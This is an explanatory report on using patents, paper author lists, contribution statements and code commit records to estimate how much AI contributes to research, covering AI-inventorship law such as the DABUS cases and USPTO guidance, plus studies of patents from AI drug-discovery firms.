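# Patents, papers and code records as evidence of how much research AI does

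## What the records are and what they could show

Research and development produces written records. Companies file patents, scientists publish papers, and programmers log the changes they make to their code. These practices are much older than AI systems that can do research work. Now that such systems write code, run experiments and draft papers, analysts have started to use these records to estimate how much of the research AI does.

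People who want to estimate how much research AI does are usually outsiders, such as civil servants, investors or forecasters, who cannot sit in on a laboratory's meetings or watch its computers. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write that evidence on AI's role in AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Patents, papers and public code look attractive by comparison because there are millions of them, they carry names and dates, and people outside the laboratory wrote most of the rules for them.

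Forecasters care most about the research that produces better AI. *AI R&D automation* is the use of AI systems to do work that goes into developing and improving AI systems. If AI makes that work faster, the next systems arrive sooner and can take on more of it, which could speed it up further. The workshop's participants disagreed about whether this would happen, with some expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and others expecting a plateau well before that. Toner and colleagues worry that people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to deal with its results. A large acceleration could also happen in secret inside a few companies, with little visible to outsiders until the resulting systems were in use. Because of that possibility, even a rough outside measure would be useful.

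The definition of AI R&D affects what an analyst should count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. It ​includes research on making AI safe. Toner and colleagues define AI R&D as work that improves what AI systems can do, including the design and manufacture of better chips. A chip patent therefore counts under Toner and colleagues' definition but has no obvious place among the four stages, while a paper on AI safety may count only under Chan, Padarath and colleagues' definition. A battery patent counts under neither, even if AI was used heavily to develop the battery.

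### Four kinds of record

A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. In the United States, it lasts up to 20 years from the filing date. The US Constitution lets Congress grant such rights to promote "the progress of science and useful arts", and Congress passed the first patent law in 1790. The applicant has to describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The description ends with the *claims*, which define exactly what the patent covers and which courts use to judge infringement. The US Code defines the *inventor* as the individual or group of individuals who invented or discovered the subject matter. The working test is conception, meaning who formed the complete idea in their mind. A company can apply for a patent and own it if the inventor has signed over the rights, but someone who only provided money cannot be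 named as an inventor.

Most inventors hire a registered attorney or agent to write their patents, as the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) recommends. The inventor then signs an oath or declaration that they believe they are the original inventor, or one of several. The wording therefore comes largely from the attorney or agent, the inventors are named according to a legal test, and neither describes how the work was done.

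Patents also appear late. The office publishes most applications 18 months after the earliest filing date they claim, and keeps them confidential until then. That date may belong to a provisional application, a cheap placeholder that the office never examines and that the inventor must follow with a full application within a year. An invention first filed in December 2026 will normally become public in June 2028. After that, anyone can read the whole file, including the exchanges between the applicant and the examiner. An applicant who does not seek protection abroad can ask the office not to publish the application, in which case the public sees the invention only if the office grants the patent.

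Researchers write the author list at the top of a scientific paper and the acknowledgements that usually appear at the end. Many journals, in medicine and well beyond it, refer to the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. The committee's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, all of which an author must meet: a substantial contribution to the design of the work or to its data, a part in drafting or critically revising the text, approval of the final version, and agreement to answer for the work. The research team, not the journal's editors, decides who qualifies. People who fall short, such as those who only raised the funds or corrected the English, go into the acknowledgements. The paper becomes public when the journal publishes it, or earlier if the authors post a preprint, a version put online before other scientists have reviewed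 it.

Author lists exist to assign credit and blame. Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, call authorship "the primary currency of academic credit" and insist that accountability comes with it. A chatbot has no use for credit and cannot answer for an error, so an author list has no reason to include one, and ICMJE tells authors to leave chatbots out. Customs also differ between fields, which can mislead anyone who counts contributions. Economists often list authors alphabetically, whereas in biology the order roughly indicates how much each author did.

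*Contribution statements* grew out of dissatisfaction with author lists, which don't show what each person did. The problem gets worse as teams grow. In 1997 the medical editor Drummond Rennie and two colleagues proposed replacing authorship with "contributorship", a published account of everyone's part in the work. Journals did not go that far, but a growing number require a short statement of who did what, published with the paper. These statements usually use NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, a list of 14 roles that became a US national standard in 2022. The roles include conceptualization, software and writing the original draft. Of all the records, contribution statements are the most relevant to how much research AI does, because they distinguish between ideas, code and prose. The roles are still coarse, since a person who wrote a ten-line script and a person who wrote the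 whole program can both be listed under "software".

Code histories work differently because software produces much of the record as the work happens. Programmers keep a project's files in a *repository*, which most of them manage with a program called Git. A *commit* is one recorded change to the repository, with an author, a date and a message explaining the change. Git fills in the author from whatever name the user has set on the computer. Programmers normally make commits on a separate copy of the project, then propose them to whoever looks after the main version. If that person accepts the commits, he or she *merges* them into the main version. A merge therefore shows that somebody accepted the code, but not necessarily that anybody read it carefully.

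A growing part of this code comes from *coding agents*. A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) run in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run it, look at the errors, try again and submit the result by itself. It often leaves a *trailer*, which the Git manual describes as a line at the end of a commit message made of a key, a colon and a value. For example, the key may be "Co-authored-by" and the value the name of an AI tool. Users can set Git to add trailers automatically or replace existing ones, so a trailer may reflect a default setting that nobody chose deliberately.

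The best-known trailer, "Signed-off-by", exists because of a lawsuit in the early 2000s, in which a company called SCO Group claimed that the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, contained SCO's code without permission. The kernel's maintainers responded with a short certificate for contributors to sign, to document who had submitted what. Under the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, a contributor who signs off certifies that they wrote the code at least in part, that they built it on work with a suitable licence, or that they are passing on code from someone else who had certified it. They need not specify which. A sign-off is therefore good evidence of who takes responsibility for the right to submit the code, but poor evidence of who or what wrote it.

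Anyone can see a commit to an open repository as soon as the programmer uploads it, and contributors under the certificate agree that the project may keep the record indefinitely. But most of the code behind the leading AI systems is in companies' private repositories, where outsiders can't see it, so it is hard to measure AI R&D automation from public repositories.

At least one mark in code records was meant for tracking AI. In the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules, the maintainers ask contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer when AI tools helped, so that people can follow how AI's role in kernel development changes. A human must still review the code, sign it off and take full responsibility for it.

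### Use, contribution and speed

"How much of the research does AI do?" can mean at least three things. It can mean how often people use AI, measured as a share of projects, papers or working days. It can mean how much of the intellectual contribution comes from AI, counted in ideas, lines of code or paragraphs. Or it can mean how much AI speeds up the research. Discussions often switch between these meanings, but the answers can differ even for a single small project.

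Suppose three researchers want a language model to run on less memory. One of them thinks of storing the older parts of a conversation in compressed form. Together they decide which experiments would test the idea and what the results mean. A coding agent writes 80 per cent of the code they merge, and a chatbot drafts every paragraph of their paper, which they then edit. They spend their time as follows.

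| Stage | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idea, design of experiments, interpretation | 3 | 3 |
| Writing code | 6 | 2 |
| Checking the AI's code | 0 | 1 |
| Running experiments on a shared computer cluster | 8 | 8 |
| Writing the paper | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 15 |

AI helped produce both the project's code and its paper, so on a simple measure use is 100 per cent. It wrote the whole first draft and most of the code but contributed none of the ideas. The project went about 1.33 times as fast (20/15).

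If the team files a patent, an outsider will see three human inventors and no mention of AI, which is correct because the invention was theirs. The author list has the same three names. The acknowledgements may mention a chatbot that helped with the writing. A frank contribution statement would list AI under software and original draft, but not under conceptualization. In the code history, about 80 per cent of commits might carry an AI trailer, if nobody turned it off. An analyst could therefore count correctly and still report AI's part in this project as zero, 80 per cent or 100 per cent. None of these figures would show that the work went a third faster.

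AI can also contribute a lot when it is used very little. Suppose the researchers write all of their own code and prose, but on the first morning one of them asks a chatbot why an earlier method failed, and the answer contains the project's central idea, compressed storage. That conversation is their only use of AI, but it saves them ten weeks of searching. The project takes 20 weeks instead of 30, a larger gain than in the first version. The code history has no trace of AI, and the patent raises a legal question about who made the invention.

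Contribution is the hardest of these quantities to measure because it has no common unit. Lines of code can be counted, and so can paragraphs, but there is no standard way to weigh a thousand lines of code against one good idea. An analyst who reports a single percentage for AI's contribution has chosen a weighting, often without noticing.

*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies what one researcher produces in a given time. *Research speed-up* is the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of a whole research programme, which also depends on computing power. The speed-up can be much smaller than the uplift. If ten teams like the one above share a single cluster, each has its code written and checked three weeks sooner but then waits in a longer queue for the same machines.

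### From a record to an estimate

Anyone using these records to make a forecast has to choose what to measure first, because data collected on use cannot later be turned into data on speed. Before counting anything, they also need to know the rule that determines what gets recorded. In nearly all countries, only a human being can be an inventor, so a count of patents listing an AI as inventor would be close to zero no matter how much AI had invented. Someone who didn't know the rule would mistake that count for evidence that AI invents almost nothing.

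The *marked share* is the share of patents, papers or commits that carry an explicit sign of AI use. It needs correcting because people often use AI and leave no sign of it, by accident or on purpose. The correction depends on the *recording rate*, the probability that a real use of AI leaves an explicit sign. If 10 per cent of a project's commits carry an AI trailer and half of all commits made with AI get one, then AI had a part in 20 per cent of the commits. If only a fifth get one, AI had a part in 50 per cent. The repository does not contain the recording rate, so counting trailers is not enough to tell which figure is right. The marked share can also overstate AI's role, for example when a tool adds its name to a change it contributed almost nothing to.

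Even a corrected count measures only AI's use or contribution. To convert it into an estimate of research speed, an analyst needs other evidence on how researchers spend their time and what holds them up. The table above used made-up figures for this. Once converted, the estimate can go into a forecast alongside other evidence, such as staff surveys, test results and spending on computers. Chan and colleagues hold that no single measure tracks AI R&D automation perfectly, and that measures with different weaknesses are most useful together.

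## Who may be named as inventor, and what a patent applicant must disclose

In the United States, only a human can be an inventor, and examiners must reject any application that names an AI system as an inventor or joint inventor. Courts there and in other countries developed this rule largely in cases brought by one man.

### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents in many countries on inventions, including a food container, that he said his AI system DABUS had made by itself. He named DABUS as the inventor. The USPTO refused his two US applications in 2020, and the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act refers to an inventor as an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human being because Congress had given no sign that it meant anything else. They did not decide whether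 a person can patent an invention made with an AI system's help, which is a far more common situation.

Thaler lost in Britain too, although one Court of Appeal judge thought he had met his obligations under the Patents Act (Managing IP, *AI can't invent, UK Supreme Court rules*). The final ruling, in 2023, held that an inventor must be a natural person and that owning the machine did not entitle Thaler to the patent (Bosse, 2025, *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*). A company therefore can't get a British patent just by owning the AI system that produced the invention.

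An appeal board of the European Patent Office rejected DABUS as an inventor in December 2021, and Japan's Intellectual Property High Court did the same in January 2025. China's patent office also requires inventors to be natural persons. India's patent office refused the DABUS application on 15 April 2026 because the machine lacks the legal status to hold rights or make the declarations that Indian law requires of an inventor. Thaler has appealed to the Delhi High Court, according to Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India’s DABUS Position*.

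South Africa is the exception. Its patent office granted a patent in 2021 that names DABUS as the inventor. But that office checks only whether the paperwork is in order, so nobody there examined whether a machine can be an inventor.

The German Federal Court of Justice held in June 2024 that an applicant can and must name a human inventor, even for an invention found with the help of AI. But it accepted a form that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. A German application can therefore mention an AI system beside the inventor's name, as a voluntary remark with no legal effect.

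These courts were deciding what "inventor" means in their statutes, so they did not need to find out what DABUS had done. The USPTO acknowledged this in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), writing that the Thaler decisions do not recognise "any limits on the current or future state of AI", and that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor if a human did them.

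US patent records would not show AI inventors even if more countries began to accept them, because the US office also excludes AI inventors named in foreign applications. An applicant who files abroad first can usually claim the earlier date for a later US application. If the foreign application names a human and an AI system, the US application must list only the human. If the foreign application names only an AI system, the office will not accept the claim to the earlier date.

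### How US law decides who invented something

The US test for inventorship is conception. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), following older court decisions, defines conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor needs a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan, and it must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research.

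Making the invention and showing that it works is a separate step, which patent lawyers call *reduction to practice*. A technician who builds a machine from an engineer's complete drawings has reduced it to practice but has not invented it. Courts accept that in fields such as chemistry, where results are hard to predict, an inventor may be unable to establish conception until an experiment has succeeded.

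Often several people contribute to the idea. US courts then apply three conditions from a 1998 case, *Pannu v. Iolab*, and a joint inventor must meet all of them:

1. The person contributed in some significant way to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention.
2. The contribution was not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention.
3. The person did more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

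In February 2024 the USPTO began applying these *Pannu factors* to people working with AI, including those with no human collaborators. In effect, it compared the human's contribution with the whole invention as if the AI system had been a colleague. Each claim in the patent needed a significant contribution from at least one human.

The office added some principles to help examiners and applicants. A person who only gave the AI system a problem might not be an inventor, though writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could count as a significant contribution. Recognising that the output was valuable was not necessarily enough. Someone who made a significant change to the output could be an inventor, as could someone who built or trained a system to solve that specific problem. Owning or overseeing the system was not enough alone.

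On 28 November 2025 the office withdrew all of this guidance. It reasoned that the Pannu factors determine which of several people are joint inventors, and that joint inventorship does not arise when one person works with AI, because an AI system is not a person. The office now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, which may "provide services and generate ideas". When one person works with AI, examiners ask only whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. When several people work with AI, examiners still apply the Pannu factors to decide which of those people are joint inventors.

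The change makes patent files less useful for measuring AI's contribution. Under the 2024 guidance, an examiner who doubted a named inventor had a reason to ask what the AI system had contributed. Now the answer matters only if it shows that no human had the complete idea. The office also presumes that the people named in an application are the true inventors, so most examiners will have no reason to ask.

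### One molecule under both sets of guidance

Suppose a chemist asks a general-purpose AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein in cancer cells. The system returns one, with its full structure. She makes the molecule by a standard method, tests it and finds that it works. Then she applies for a patent on it, naming herself as the only inventor.

Under the 2024 guidance her claim would have been doubtful. She had only posed a problem, and making the molecule by a standard method was reduction to practice. Her best argument would have been the experiment, because the office accepted that in certain situations a successful test of an AI system's output could count as a significant contribution, even if the person could not establish conception before it. That would have helped her if nobody could have predicted the result. If any skilled chemist could have seen from the structure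 that the molecule would work, she would probably have failed. She would then have had to cancel or amend the claim, because nobody else could have been named as inventor.

The USPTO's own drug example, *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, leaves out this case. In its first scenario, a ready-made neural network ranks about 20,000 known compounds by how strongly they should bind to a mutated protein in prostate cancer. A professor, Marisa, picks the top six, and her postdoctoral fellow, Naz, makes and tests them. The best one also binds to the normal protein, which could cause side effects, so Marisa and Naz change its structure. They are the inventors of the new compound. Raghu, who ran the network, and Lauren, who trained and maintains it, are not inventors.

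In the second scenario, Raghu and Marisa build and train a new generative model to design a better drug for this target, and the model outputs the molecule that they patent. The office treats both as inventors, mainly because they built the model to solve this specific problem. Neither scenario covers a person who takes a finished molecule from an AI system that someone else built for general use.

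The 2025 guidance seems to help the chemist, because once she has read the system's answer, she can describe the molecule exactly and needs only ordinary skill to make it. The patent office also cites an 1853 Supreme Court decision about Samuel Morse's telegraph, which held that an inventor may get information from books or by talking to experts. On that reading, she conceived the molecule with the help of a tool.

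The argument against her is that conception means forming the idea, and she received hers complete. The office's 2024 guidance cited *Solvay v. Honeywell*, in which the Federal Circuit found that deriving another's invention and appreciating it did not amount to conception. The office has withdrawn that guidance, but it cannot overturn the case. However, the earlier inventors in *Solvay* were human, and a court might decide that nobody can "derive" an invention from a tool. The 2025 guidance does not settle the point, and the office's view does not bind the courts.

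If the chemist had found a fault in the molecule and redesigned it, as Marisa and Naz did, she would have a strong claim under either text. Raghu's position in the second scenario is now less certain, because he built the model without knowing which molecule it would produce, and the office has withdrawn the principle that supported him.

Lawyers have noticed these gaps. Masanka (2026), in *The Human Element*, writes that doubt remains when a person relies heavily on AI. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* criticizes the guidance for ignoring differences between AI models, even though who conceived a compound may depend on the type of model used. AIPPI's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* points out that the guidance offers no route to a patent for an invention made by AI alone. If a court found that no human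 had conceived the molecule, then, nobody could patent it.

In *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, Goldstein and Holman (2026) argue that AI systems already invent or co-invent molecules, and that the patent office avoids acknowledging this by calling the systems laboratory tools. They want the law to let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming any inventor. At present, a chemist who got a molecule from an AI system fills in the inventor field in the same way as a chemist who designed one by hand. The reform would also improve the record, because an empty inventor field would be a sign that AI may have made the invention.

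### What the applicant must tell the office about AI

US patent applicants have a duty to disclose some things that could count against them. The USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure, Candor, and Good Faith* reproduces and explains the federal regulation that imposes this duty, 37 CFR 1.56. The duty binds each named inventor, each attorney or agent who works on the application, and anyone else on the applicant's side who is substantively involved. They must disclose everything they know to be *material to patentability*. Information is material if it adds something to the file and either would show, unless rebutted, that a claim is unpatentable, or conflicts with an argument the applicant makes for the patent, or both. The duty lasts until the USPTO grants the patent or the applicant abandons the application. Breaking it in bad faith, even over one claim, can make every claim in the patent invalid.

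The use of AI is not material in itself. The office stated in its USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) that there is "no per se requirement" to report AI tools used in inventing. It also imposed no general duty to report that AI drafted the application. This notice refers to the inventorship test that the office has since withdrawn, but lawyers still rely on its approach to disclosure. Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, explains that an exchange with an AI system can trigger the duty because of the information it turned up, but not merely because AI was involved. (An IDS, or information disclosure statement, is the form on which applicants list such information.)

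Applicants must disclose AI use when it undermines the claim that a human made the invention. The office's 2024 notice gives the example of an applicant who tries to patent versions of the invention that an AI drafting tool added and the inventors never thought of. If there is a real question whether any human contributed enough to a claim, the prompts and the system's answers may be material, and if so, the applicant should submit them. Since November 2025 the test has been whether a human conceived the claimed invention, so evidence that no human did should still be material. The office's manual also lists "inventorship conflicts" among the matters covered by the duty to disclose. The 2025 guidance does not address disclosing AI use.

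Even a material fact about AI may never appear in the patent file. The duty to disclose applies to each claim only while that claim is pending. If an attorney realises that an AI system alone came up with one version of a product, the applicant can cancel the claim to that version and no longer has to disclose facts that matter only to that claim. The remaining patent then covers only what humans conceived, and the file need not mention the AI system's part. In another common case, an AI search tool finds an old publication that describes part of the invention. The applicant must submit the publication if it is material, but need not report how it was found.

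Another regulation, 37 CFR 1.105, lets examiners require information that they reasonably need to examine an application, even if it is not material. In 2024 the office confirmed that examiners can use this rule to ask about inventorship when they have a reasonable basis for doubting a named inventor's contribution. An application that lists human inventors and leaves out AI gives them no such basis. The office expected applicants to submit information about inventorship only rarely.

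Companies may hold much better evidence in private. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises them to document human conception of an invention as it happens, in case somebody later challenges the patent. Such notes could show in detail what the AI system proposed and what the researchers did with it. The public might see them if the patent ended up in court, but few patents do, and companies have commercial reasons to keep the notes confidential.

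US rules therefore don't require patent applicants to state separately that they used AI, and the German ruling allows applicants to mention it but does not require them to. Forms differ by country, so anyone using another office's records should check its form before drawing conclusions from applications that don't mention AI.

Patents also mention AI when it is part of the invention. In its 2026 guidelines, the European Patent Office reminds applicants to describe an AI invention's mathematical methods and training datasets in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it, according to Mondaq's *2026 EPO Guidelines*. An applicant could follow that rule for a neural network that humans designed without help from AI.

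The US drug example shows that such mentions can mislead. The first claim in Marisa's application covers a method of finding and making a drug, and it mentions a neural network because using the network is a step in the method. The second covers the resulting compound and consists of a chemical formula. The network helped with both, but a search of the claims would find it only in the first. The description also mentions the network, but if Marisa had wanted to patent only the compound, she could have described how to make and use it without explaining how she found it.

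### The copyright register

The US Copyright Office does ask applicants about AI. It too accepts only humans as authors, and Thaler also challenged that rule, over a picture he said an AI system had made. A federal court called human authorship a "bedrock requirement of copyright", an appeals court agreed in 2025, and the Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case, as Holland & Knight (2026) report.

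Under guidance from March 2023, an applicant for copyright registration must disclose any AI-generated material in the work that is more than trivial, describe what the human author contributed, and exclude the AI-generated part from the claim. A registration can cover the text of a book and leave out the AI-generated pictures, so the office needs to know which is which. Patent rules differ because a patent claim covers one invention as a whole, and the applicant cannot exclude the part of the idea that came from a machine.

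The register can show how many applicants declared AI-generated material, in what kinds of work, and how this changed over time. For registered software, it can show that the owner excluded some AI-generated code. But each entry has only a short description, which doesn't measure how much of the work AI produced. The description also depends on the applicant's honesty and on a judgement about what counts as trivial.

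For research, the limited coverage of copyright registrations is a bigger problem. Copyright exists as soon as someone writes a work down, and registration is voluntary, although owners of US works need it before they can sue for infringement. An AI company that keeps its training code secret has little reason to register it. Copyright also protects only the way an author expresses an idea, so a researcher who got a new training method from an AI system and described it in her own words would not have to disclose the AI's contribution when registering the text.

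## Looking for AI's part in patent data

Patent offices publish large counts of "AI patents", which cover inventions *about* AI, such as a new way to train a neural network. The counts don't show whether an AI system helped to make those inventions, although people sometimes quote them as evidence that AI has begun to do research.

### Counts of AI patents

The USPTO's *Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers* sorts 13,244,037 granted patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023 by whether they contain any of eight AI technologies, such as machine learning or computer vision. Machine-learning models do the sorting, an approach that Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) call patent landscaping in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*. Researchers generally give a model some patents that belong to a technology and some that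 don't, and the model estimates how likely every other document is to belong. The model classifies the invention and has no information on how the inventors worked.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, counts *patent families*, which are groups of applications for the same invention, often in several countries. WIPO's *The GenAI Landscape Is Getting Bigger And More Competitive* (July 2026) counted more than 37,000 newly published generative AI families in 2025, up from about 14,000 in 2023. Generative AI families made up 8.7 per cent of all AI-related families, according to a WIPO press release reprinted by the Belarusian patent authority (NCIP, 2026). If that share refers to 2025, patent offices published roughly 430,000 AI-related families that year.

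Most academic work uses the same kind of definition. *Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* (2026) notes that most studies of AI innovation rely on patents and pick out those linked to AI technologies.

Counts of AI patents cover inventions that are AI technologies, whether or not an AI system helped create them. They include a patent on a speech recogniser that an engineer designed without AI, but not a patent on a molecule that an AI system designed. If a coding agent works out a better way to train language models, a patent on the method is counted too, but nothing distinguishes it from the engineer's. For AI R&D automation, a count of AI patents therefore gives at best the number of patents an analyst would have to search for AI's contributions.

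### Searching for mentions of AI tools

The obvious way to look for AI's part in patents is to search their descriptions for phrases such as "neural network" or the names of AI tools. One can test this method by checking how often companies known to use AI mention AI in their patents.

In *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, the law professor Arti Rai looked for mentions of AI in drug companies' patents. Her team started with 508 firms from PitchBook, a database of companies that have raised venture capital. They kept the 28 firms that had at least three patents and whose marketing suggested that they relied on AI alone to find drugs, then added 12 from an earlier review of AI-based firms with drugs in clinical trials. They set aside the firms' software patents and read the rest, which covered molecules and ways to use or formulate them. As of December 2023, only 4 of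 these 135 patents mentioned the use of AI anywhere.

If AI had a part in all 135 inventions, the recording rate was about 3 per cent, and an analyst would have to multiply the number of patents found by about 34 to estimate how many involved AI. With only four hits, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 14 to about 120 by chance alone. Rai also warns that some firms may have exaggerated their use of AI, in which case fewer of the inventions involved it and the true recording rate was higher. There is no reason to expect the same rate in other fields, such as battery research.

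Drug patents contain little information about how the drugs were discovered, whether or not AI was involved. Rai read 50 other drug patents and found that they generally mentioned only the earlier molecules that chemists had altered to make the new drug. Under US law, how an invention was made cannot count against its patentability, and AI drug firms have cited that rule when arguing against disclosure. But the 50 patents disclosed more than the AI firms' patents did. In Duke Law's *AI is flooding the zone with patents* (2025), Rai suggests that the firms leave AI out because they fear problems over human inventorship.

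Searching for one named tool gives a less ambiguous count. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, appears in more than 400 successful patent applications, according to company data that Kahn (2025) reports in *Five years on, Google DeepMind’s AlphaFold shows why science may be AI’s killer app*. More than 40,000 papers cite the original AlphaFold work, about a hundred for every patent. Part of that gap exists because scientists are expected to cite their tools and patent attorneys are not. A mention is also weak evidence that AlphaFold contributed to the invention, because an applicant may use a predicted structure only as background.

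Heavy use of a tool also doesn't mean that every kind of related research speeds up. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* finds that the rate at which biologists determined protein structures by experiment hardly changed after July 2021, when they suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of structures predicted by AlphaFold.

Because patent text so rarely reveals AI use, Janet Freilich and Rai selected patents by company in a 2025 study in *Science*. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) describes the design. Freilich and Rai took 77 patents on compounds from companies that market themselves as AI drug developers. They matched each with a random small-molecule patent that the same law firm had filed for a non-AI company of the same size class, with a priority date within two years of the first patent's. Of the AI companies' patents, 23 per cent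 included experiments in living organisms, compared with 47 per cent of the others. The AI companies had tested an average of 0.8 compounds per patent in this way, and the others 3.1.

Missing animal data in a drug patent is a poor sign of AI. Suppose that a tenth of all drug patents come from AI companies. Among patents without animal data, their share would rise only to about 14 per cent, because more than half of the ordinary patents lack it too. The molecules themselves don't help either, at least so far. In *Using Patents to Assess the Novelty of AI-Generated Drugs*, Freilich and Rai report preliminary results that the average AI-generated drug is no more novel than the controls.

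A more serious limitation of the comparison, which Freilich and Rai acknowledge, is that the ordinary companies may also use AI, and their patents don't show it. IPKat points out that many large drug companies work with AI firms or build their own AI tools. The study therefore compares two kinds of company, and cannot isolate the effect of AI or estimate how many drug patents AI had a part in.

### From a known drug to its patents

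Working backwards from a drug with a well-documented history avoids the problem of detecting AI's role from the patent alone. The best case so far is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for lung fibrosis (scarring of the lungs), which is now entering the last stage of clinical trials. Insilico said in a press release that its generative AI platform discovered the compound. According to Le Fil IA's *Quand une IA conçoit un médicament, à qui revient le mérite ?* (2026), the patent on the chemical structure does not mention AI and lists five people as inventors, including Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov.

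Insilico's scientists published a much fuller account in *Nature Biotechnology*, which the law firm Steptoe summarises in *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III*. One AI system, PandaOmics, searched for proteins that a fibrosis drug might act on and ranked one called TNIK first among the candidates of its type. The researchers chose the site on TNIK where the molecule should bind. A second system, Chemistry42, ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose structures for that site, and the researchers added a chemical constraint to narrow the results. People then chose which of the varied candidates to make and test. It took about 18 months to get from finding the target to nominating a drug candidate.

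On this account, AI contributed a great deal to the target and the molecule, while people set up the search and made the choices. None of this appears in the two US patents. One claims a group of compounds that includes rentosertib, and the other claims methods of using such compounds to block a protein. The list of inventors may well be correct under the legal test.

There are enough publicised cases for a larger study. Rai cites a 2024 review that found 165 drugs with reported AI use in their development, of which 164 were still experimental. Each case needs reading, because the developer of the one approved drug had used statistical methods only to estimate whether a trial would succeed, which has nothing to do with inventing the drug. Even a perfect study of such a list could not give the share of all new drugs that AI helped to invent, because the list depends on what companies choose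 to publicise. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of AI-discovered materials with the patents.

### Detecting AI-written text

Another approach is to use a detector to check whether a language model wrote the patent, but this measures AI's part in the drafting rather than the invention. The detector will flag a patent for a door hinge that an engineer designed alone if an attorney used a chatbot to write it up, and it will miss an AI-designed molecule if she wrote the patent without AI.

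The method is undeveloped even as a measure of drafting. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (2025) compares 80 patents written by people with 80 generated by two drafting tools. The human texts mostly had surface errors such as typing mistakes, while the AI texts had more structural faults, such as descriptions that did not match the drawings. A detector might use that difference until the tools improve. But the study's accuracy figures, as high as 99.74 per cent for one module, are for finding defects in a text, not identifying who or what wrote it. There seems to be no published estimate of the AI-written share of real patent filings.

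Any estimate of AI's part in patent writing has to account for changes that were already under way. Across 7.6 million US applications, the average description grew from about 7,600 words in 2005 to more than 13,000 in early 2025, or about 2.7 per cent a year, while the number of claims fell, according to Patently-O's *The Expanding Patent Document* (2026). Most of that growth came before attorneys had language models that could draft anything. An analyst who compared patents from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and attributed all the extra length to AI, would be including growth from the older trend.

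### How old the newest patents are

All of these methods also rely on data that lags behind the research, because patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing. If a company makes an invention and files for a patent in December 2026, the application becomes public in June 2028, and the patent office might grant the patent in 2029 or 2030. If the company spends six months on tests before filing, the application becomes public in December 2028.

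Google's patent on the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, followed this pattern. Google first filed in May 2017, and its researchers posted their paper on the design in June. The patent application became public only in November 2018, 17 months after the paper, and the US patent office granted the patent in October 2019.

The same arithmetic applies to the counts above. Families that first appeared in 2025 mostly go back to filings between mid-2023 and mid-2024, so WIPO's latest figures reflect what companies thought worth patenting then. The US dataset covers documents published up to the end of 2023, which normally means inventions first filed by mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. Rai's 135 patents are at least as old. Her recording rate may not hold for companies that now use general-purpose chatbots and agents, and it will be years before new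 filings show whether it does.

Publication delays can also create a false decline in the most recent years of patent counts by filing date, because many applications are still secret. A Royal Society report on AI inventions includes such a warning about its figures for 2021 to 2023.

### Filings before and after a company adopts AI

A researcher could count how many patent applications a company files per inventor before and after it adopts AI, and compare the change with that at similar companies that did not adopt it. This would work even if no patent mentioned AI, and it comes closer to measuring output than the other methods do.

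No reliable study of this kind seems to exist. The nearest is *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025), which measures start-ups' AI capability by their AI job advertisements and by how often news reports and social media link them to AI. Software start-ups with AI capability one standard deviation higher registered about 0.6 more new software products in the following year. However, the study counts copyright registrations rather than patents, and it counts nothing per inventor. Start-ups that advertise many AI jobs may also have more money or better managers, although the study tries to adjust for such differences.

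The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has said that the data cannot be trusted in a study that researchers thought, for six months, was much better evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student in economics, posted the paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, in November 2024. It described a materials company with more than 1,000 researchers that had given an AI tool to its teams in random order, which would have ruled out most other explanations for any difference between them. According to the paper, teams with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product innovations (The Decoder, *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*).

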